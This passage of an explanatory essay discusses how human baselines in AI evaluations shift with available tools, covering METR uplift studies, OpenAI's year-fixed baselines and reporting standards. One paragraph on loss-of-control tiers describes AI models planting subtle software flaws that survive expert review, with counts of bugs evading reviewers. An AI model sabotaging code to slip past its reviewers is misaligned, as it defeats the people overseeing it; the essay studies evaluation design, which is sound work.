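Tools also change from year to year, and an assisted human was much easier to outperform in 2022 than now. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment that year, assisted participants used a chatbot that answered only about 66% of the exam questions correctly on its own, even with the best prompting method.

In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. METR randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The standard set by a baseline of "a person with AI for eight hours" would therefore depend on which model the person had.

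Everyone in the pilot had AI help, so METR avoided the recruitment problem it had with open-source developers, who had to do some tasks without AI. But comparing two models can't show how much either one adds to a person working alone.

A baseline that moves with the technology can also hide large changes. If each of five successive models makes people 10% more productive than the one before, the total gain is 61%. Someone who only compares each new model with the previous one will see five small steps and may never raise a concern. The same can happen when people judge whether humans can still oversee a model. If overseers' tools always include the latest model, its lead over assisted humans may stay small while its lead over unassisted humans keeps growing.

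### Tying the baseline to a year

OpenAI has dealt with this by tying its baselines to specific years. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the "baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so a new model can't seem harmless merely because last year's chatbot was almost as helpful. For AI that speeds up AI research, the framework compares OpenAI's researchers with their own "2024 baseline".

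OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, still uses the wording of the 2021 clause in the second of its three tiers for biological and chemical risk. When OpenAI (2026) announced that document in May, it called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

These clauses concern what AI adds to an attacker or a researcher, but OpenAI's tiers for loss of control involve oversight, and their baseline is vague. One second-tier example is the ability to insert subtle software flaws that "survive expert review". The framework doesn't specify whether the experts have AI help. In the earlier example of 100 planted bugs, 60 survived a reviewer working alone and 35 survived a reviewer with an assistant, so the same model could look much more dangerous if the experts are assumed to work alone. OpenAI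 calls most of these tiers exploratory and expects that they may change.

OpenAI also leaves some baselines undated. It places a model in the lowest tier for biological and chemical risk if the model offers little advantage over "publicly available information or search engines". Search engines now include AI-written answers, and anyone can download a capable open model. Unless OpenAI also reads this clause as referring to 2021, the baseline will rise as public tools improve.

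Limiting people to the tools they had before AI takes some effort. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, told its human participants not to use AI unless a task explicitly allowed it. They could use the rest of the internet and had up to five hours per task. Participants hired through the freelancing site Upwork had to record their screens so that the researchers could verify their completion times and confirm that they hadn't used AI.

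Limiting participants to 2021 tools doesn't recreate the conditions of 2021, because the web now contains a great deal of AI-written text, and participants may have learned their skills with AI or let some of them fade. The more basic limitation is that a 2021 toolset excludes the AI assistants that today's overseers have. This keeps comparisons consistent from year to year, but the results can't show whether oversight is feasible today.

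### Reporting what people had

Another solution is to let the baseline vary and record exactly what it was. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the test conditions, and any differences between the human and AI tests. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and to give another point of reference.

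Estimates may also depend on participants' experience with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends recording people's previous use of AI tools, understanding of AI and skill at the task before assigning them to groups. It describes AI literacy and expertise as likely to affect the benefit of AI help more than anything else. Two teams could give reviewers the same assistant for the same length of time and get different results because one team's reviewers had already used it every day for a year.

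Most published human baselines include a score but not enough detail to reproduce it. In the *HumanVQA* audit, 47 of the 49 human baselines include a numerical score, but only one includes a screen resolution and only one includes a time limit.

Leaving out which tools people used matters even when AI capability is measured in human hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, introduced the time horizon, which is the time people typically take on tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR timed people with relevant expertise, but the definition doesn't mention their tools. Suppose that a model's horizon is nine hours when experts work without AI. If AI help made those experts 1.8 times as fast on every task, the same model would have a horizon of five hours and would seem less capable only because the people had better tools.

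The tasks can also go out of date. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used to measure the original time horizon took human contractors eight hours or less, so METR has had to build new ones as models improve. A full record of tools, time and skill would let later researchers repeat an old comparison, but the tasks could still be too easy for newer models.
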